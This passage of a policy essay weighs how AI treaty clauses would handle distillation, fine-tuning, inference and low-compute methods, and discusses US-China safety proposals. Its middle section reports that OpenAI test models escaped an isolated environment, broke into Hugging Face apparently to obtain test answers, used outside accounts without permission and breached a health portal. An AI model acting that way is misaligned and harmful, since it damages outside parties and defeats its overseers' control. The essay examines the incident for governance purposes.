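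| Small model distilled from a large one | Not covered, because the run is too small | Covered, but small developers are hard to find | Prohibited if the risk is grave, but routine inspections would miss it |
| Fine-tuned open-weight model | Covered only above 10²³ FLOP | Covered, along with the decision to publish the original | Prohibited if the risk is grave; routine inspections cover only large runs |
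| Capability gained through inference | Location of large groups of chips covered, but not this use of them | Covered as use | Prohibited if the risk is grave, and inspectors already visit large sites |
| New method needing little computation | Not covered | Covered, but almost undetectable | Prohibited if the risk is grave, but almost undetectable |
| Unreleased system that harms outsiders in a test | Test not covered, though the training may be | Covered as testing | Prohibited if the risk is grave, and a foreign government can demand an inspection |

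Drafters could try to add distillation to the schedule, for instance by listing any training on more than 100,000 answers from a covered model. A company that sells access to its model might notice a customer who asks for that many answers. US officials already accuse China of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract abilities from American systems, the Associated Press reports. But if the covered model has open weights, the developer of the smaller model can generate the answers on its own computers, where nobody else will see them.

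Ordinary fine-tuning of DeepSeek's V3 would take about 1 per cent of the computation used to train it, or 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, which is a third of the schedule's limit. Under the lifecycle clause, a company would have to consider what strangers might do with its weights before publishing them, because it could not stop them afterwards. However, "appropriate measures" has no fixed meaning, so the company might satisfy the clause with a written assessment and then publish anyway.

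The combined clause has a practical advantage for inference, because inspectors who check training at a large site could also see how many chip-hours go into running models. But to find out whether those models were being used to design a weapon or to answer homework questions, inspectors would have to examine the prompts or the answers, which contain customers' private information. Groups of 16 chips or fewer would stay outside routine inspection.

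None of the clauses deals well with a new method that needs little computation. The general prohibition would let governments act without first amending the treaty, and it would give a whistleblower a breach to report, but somebody would still have to find out about the method in time. A ban on the research might delay the discovery of such a method, though half of the innovations Scher discusses needed so few chips that inspectors would probably not have detected the experiments.

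#### The Hugging Face incident

The case of an unreleased system has already occurred. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. OpenAI (2026) says the test involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that it never intended to release. OpenAI had reduced the models' usual refusals to help with cyberattacks so it could measure their full ability. The models got out of the isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test. Hugging Face staff detected and stopped the intrusion, and OpenAI's security team noticed the activity separately. The models had also used four accounts on other services without permission.

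CyberScoop's *Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the behavior first appeared in OpenAI's research environment more than two months before the July break-in. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company's technical report showed it had missed or failed to act on several signs that models were escaping from their test environments.

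The schedule clause would not have covered the test. It might still have prevented the incident, because both models almost certainly took more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train and so would have needed authorisation. But this depends on the threshold being very low. If officials had authorised the training, or if the threshold had been 10²⁷ FLOP, OpenAI could have run the same test without breaking any rule.

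The lifecycle clause names testing, so OpenAI would have had a duty to prevent harm. The company could reply that it had used an isolated environment, which sounds like an appropriate measure. The missed warnings would count against it, but only investigators with access to its internal records could show that the company had those warnings.

Under the combined clause, another government could demand such an investigation. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR, an American research group that tests AI models, thinks outsiders should examine which safeguards were active, whether the agents deceived people or worked together, and whether particular training runs had encouraged the behavior. METR says a full investigation could take weeks or months. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked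 Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and another group, Redwood Research, to analyse only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period does not include May, when the behavior first appeared. OpenAI is unlikely to welcome Chinese officials for three months when it limited friendly investigators to one week.

The wording about "others" also matters, because a treaty might cover only harm to people abroad, on the view that each government can deal with harm at home. Hugging Face has its headquarters in New York, so a break-in there might not count under that wording. VOA reports that Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. That breach would count under either wording.

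A reporting duty would be easier to agree on than inspections. Drafters could add "unauthorised access by an AI system to an outside computer" to the schedule and require a government to report each case within a few days. This would cover research, testing and public use while still giving officials a definite event to look for. It would not prevent the first incident, and a company could hide one that the victim never noticed. Paul Triolo, a technology consultant, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic laws requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents to them.

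### Combined designs

The MIRI draft comes closest to the combined clause. It forbids superintelligence by any means and adds limits on chips, training and research. In return, countries may keep running their AI chips as long as inspectors can verify that nobody uses them for prohibited training, which Scher and colleagues describe as a reason to join. But the draft's general ban covers only work towards superintelligence, so it would not necessarily apply to an ordinary model that escaped from a test and damaged a hospital.

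The layered design in The Indian Express, with its tests, incident reports and limited inspections, divides the work among several agreements and institutions. National laws would bind the laboratories, and an international scientific body like the one on climate change would establish the facts. This design could have handled the Hugging Face incident through national law and compulsory reporting, without foreign inspectors. Governments could also adopt one layer while they argued about another, though they might then adopt only the easy ones. The columnist recalls that a UN group on cyber security first met in 2004 and produced its 11 voluntary norms in 2015.

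AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports much narrower proposals, made in September 2026 by Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University. Sisson wants only humans to be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang would ban AI from deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, and would also protect energy, finance and healthcare. He also proposes a shared definition of "meaningful human control" and a military hotline for AI incidents.

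AsiaOne's account mentions no limits on chips, training runs or weights. The proposal names uses and outcomes, which each government could control in its own forces without inspecting the other's laboratories. It would do little about the first four cases in the table. In the fifth, a hotline could help one government explain that an attack was an accident, if the other government answered. AsiaOne cites the China specialist Carla Freeman, who points out that Chinese officials did not answer American calls during the dispute over a suspected spy balloon in February 2023. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposal.

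Chinese experts from the same dialogue are cautious about going further. In the essay collection *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University calls a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic. He thinks a lack of trust and the difficulty of verification will limit military cooperation for now, and suggests first agreeing on how to sort civilian AI risks into tiers. Those tiers could later become the basis of a schedule, though Sun does not propose one.

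### What combining costs

Under a combined treaty, companies must pass two tests. A developer that stays under every threshold in the schedule must still judge whether its work creates a grave risk. Chemical companies face a similar double test, but chemists have long experience of what makes a substance toxic. Nobody has comparable experience with AI, so cautious companies might abandon harmless projects, while bolder ones might proceed without knowing whether their projects are allowed. The parties could publish examples and let developers request rulings in advance, which would help but require staff.

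Inspectors would also need a wider range of skills, since some would count chips and others would review code, test models or interview researchers. Baker and colleagues see an advantage in using several independent methods, because a cheat would have to defeat all of them. But each method needs its own equipment and staff, and gives spies another opportunity. Baker and colleagues also warn that verification could concentrate information and power, and they want several parties to approve any enforcement action.

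Governments would probably find the loss of control harder to accept than the complexity. A government that signs a schedule knows roughly what it is giving up, but one that signs a general prohibition accepts that other states may one day accuse it of a breach nobody had in mind when it signed. The right to demand an inspection makes this worse, because the United States and China could each use it to look inside the other's successful laboratories. If drafters let the accused government refuse an inspection, the general prohibition loses much of its force.

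Negotiators might do as they did in 1963 and keep the parts that are easy to verify while dropping the rest. For AI, this could mean rules for large training runs and none for small experiments or internal tests. Alternatively, they could keep the general prohibition but limit inspections to the schedule, relying on consultations and incident reports for everything else. The treaty would then forbid a dangerous test without giving anyone a reliable way to discover it, although a public accusation might still carry some weight.

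The easiest version for governments to accept would not limit training at all. War on the Rocks considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare every training run above a certain size and let the other side monitor it. Both could continue developing AI without being taken by surprise. Even this would appeal only to a government that did not expect a small lead to become a lasting monopoly, because a country that was ahead and expected one would have little reason to warn its rival.
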